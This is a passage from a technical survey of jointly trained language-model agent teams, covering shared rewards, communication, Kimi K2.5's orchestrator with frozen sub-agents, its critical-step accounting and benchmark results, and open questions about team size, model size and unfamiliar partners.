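Removing the messages but keeping the team reward lowered performance by 19 points. The communicating team's lead over solo agents was at most 9.4 points, so the silent team must have been about ten points worse than agents trained alone. The sceptic would expect this, because when one agent finds the exit, its three teammates get the same advantage regardless of what they were doing.

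The gain in this task came from communication more than from the shared reward. Agents that could send messages but were rewarded only for finding the exit themselves did about as well as agents with a shared reward. The shared reward mattered much more in another task, where each agent holds one number and one of them has to submit the full sorted list. Teams of four Qwen3-0.6B agents succeeded 93% of the time with a shared reward and 13% with individual ones, because sending a number helps only the sender's teammates. A single model with all the numbers would only need to sort them, so this result is useful for training a team when the information is already divided, but it isn't evidence that dividing it is better.

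In the exploration test, Jha and colleagues did not compare the team with a single agent given four times the token allowance. That agent would take longer, but it could remember where it had been and wouldn't need messages to avoid repeating work. The researchers also trained each system only once and tested on 32 problems. Without an initial round of training on demonstrations, the team had no significant advantage over solo agents.

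### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an approach that falls between joint training and a single agent. An orchestrator breaks a task into parts and creates sub-agents to work on them in parallel. The sub-agents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, and during training the orchestrator treats their replies as outside information, like search results.

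Moonshot froze the sub-agents to avoid unstable training and uncertainty about which agent deserved credit for a result. With the sub-agents frozen, only the orchestrator's decisions have to be evaluated. To save computation, Moonshot started with small sub-agents and later moved to larger ones.

The orchestrator can still learn bad habits. One is serial collapse, in which it stops creating sub-agents and does everything itself. The other is what Moonshot calls spurious parallelism, in which it creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The reward has a term against each:

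$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

Here $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards creating sub-agents, $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards the subtasks they complete, and $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result. Moonshot reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero over training, so by the end only the final result is rewarded.

Moonshot also limits the length of a run by its critical steps, which count only the slowest sub-agent in each parallel group:

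$$\text{CriticalSteps}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S^{(t)}_{\text{main}}+\max_i S^{(t)}_{\text{sub},i}\Big)$$

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 10, 12 and 30 steps. The stage takes 31 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same 52 steps of work into 17, 17 and 18, the stage takes 19. Adding sub-agents reduces the number of critical steps only if it shortens the longest job.

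These are the scores for the swarm and for the same model working alone:

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.5 alone | Kimi K2.5 swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, hard research questions | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch, broad information gathering | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. However, much of its lead on BrowseComp may come from having more context in total. Each sub-agent has its own context and returns only the relevant results, whereas a single agent's context fills up. When Moonshot let the single agent discard old material, its score rose from 60.6 to 74.9, cutting the swarm's lead from 17.8 points to 3.5. The report has no comparison at equal total tokens, and critical steps leave out most of the work that parallel sub-agents do.

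The report also does not compare frozen sub-agents with trained ones, so Moonshot's reasons for freezing them are plausible but untested there. In the closest experiment, however, Hong and colleagues got better results from training the main agent and the sub-agent together than from training the main agent alone, although this required a separate rating of the sub-agent's work.

Academic researchers have tried the same division on a smaller scale. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) describes a small model that directs a pool of models with 20 to 30 billion parameters. The orchestrator first learns to imitate 4,470 successful runs, then trains with reinforcement learning on 3,742 maths problems. It can make up to four calls at once in each of 12 rounds.

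A model can learn to start many sub-agents without learning to save time. *SwarmBench* (2026) counts how many sub-agents run at once and measures speedup as the time the work would take in sequence divided by the time it actually took. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once on average, but its speedup was no higher than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

### What developers have disclosed

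In the literature and company material that Zhang had collected by May 2026, Moonshot was the only large developer that explicitly disclosed training a swarm's orchestrator by reinforcement learning. OpenAI has described how its Codex app manages coding agents in parallel, and Anthropic has described how Claude Code hands work to sub-agents, but neither had disclosed by then whether it trains models specifically to coordinate.

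Developers use teams of agents on large projects, but that doesn't show that they train them jointly. In one Anthropic project, 16 copies of Claude wrote a C compiler of about 100,000 lines over about 2,000 sessions. Jha and colleagues mention an OpenAI project that used tens of thousands of agents on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. They also mention Avalon-M1, a jointly trained team in which a "CEO" agent hires specialists. They say its developers haven't shown that it beats independent attempts by a single model trained on the same budget.

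Most agent teams in the academic work Zhang surveys complete a task in 10 to 100 steps, while Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K2.5 gives a limit of 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps. Zhang cautions that such figures describe what a product can do, and that Moonshot hasn't published enough for others to reproduce its training. Cost is one obstacle to other groups training at this scale, especially with methods that sample several runs per task.

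### Larger teams, larger models and new partners

Most of the jointly trained teams in the literature have two or three agents. Jha and colleagues trained theirs with four agents and tested them with up to 16. In the number-sharing task, the jointly trained teams still clearly outperformed teams trained in other ways at sizes up to 12, but every method did poorly at 16.

Team size matters there because larger teams need more reliable communication, even if each agent's own task stays the same. If each message arrives and is correctly recorded with probability $q$, an agent that needs a number from every teammate gets them all with probability $q^{N-1}$. With $q$ = 0.95, that is 86% in a team of four and 46% in a team of 16. A team of 16 needs $q$ = 0.99 to get back to 86%. Assigning credit also gets harder, at least in chains, where C3 could barely rank the opening messages of ten agents.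 In MARFT, adding agents didn't reliably help either.

There is less evidence on the effect of model size. In the comparisons with trained single models described here, no agent in a team had more than 4 billion parameters. Hong and colleagues jointly trained agents based on a 30-billion-parameter model, but didn't compare them with a single model given the same training. Kimi K2.5 has about a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active at a time, but its sub-agents were frozen. A stronger model might gain less from a partner because it can do more alone, or more because it passes on information more reliably. No experiment described here separates these effects.

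Unfamiliar partners are the least studied of the three. MAPoRL's debaters carried their skill over to new tasks, but not to new teammates. Jha and colleagues gave agents random names in every run to keep them from learning habits tied to one teammate, but all the agents were copies of the same model. Moonshot's orchestrator worked with sub-agents of different sizes during training, which might make it more adaptable, but the report includes no test of it with another developer's model.

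Wang, Liu and Ding (2026) make the most direct claim of this kind in *Reinforced Collaboration in Multi-Agent Flow Networks*. They report that their trained system, MANGO, also works with language models that weren't used in training. MANGO uses reinforcement learning only to choose which agent acts next, and it improves the agents by rewriting their prompts without changing their weights. It bases each choice on written descriptions of the agents' roles and examples of their work, which would make it easier to replace the model behind an agent. The result is evidence about choosing partners, but it doesn't show whether agents whose own weights were trained together could work with an agent from outside the team.
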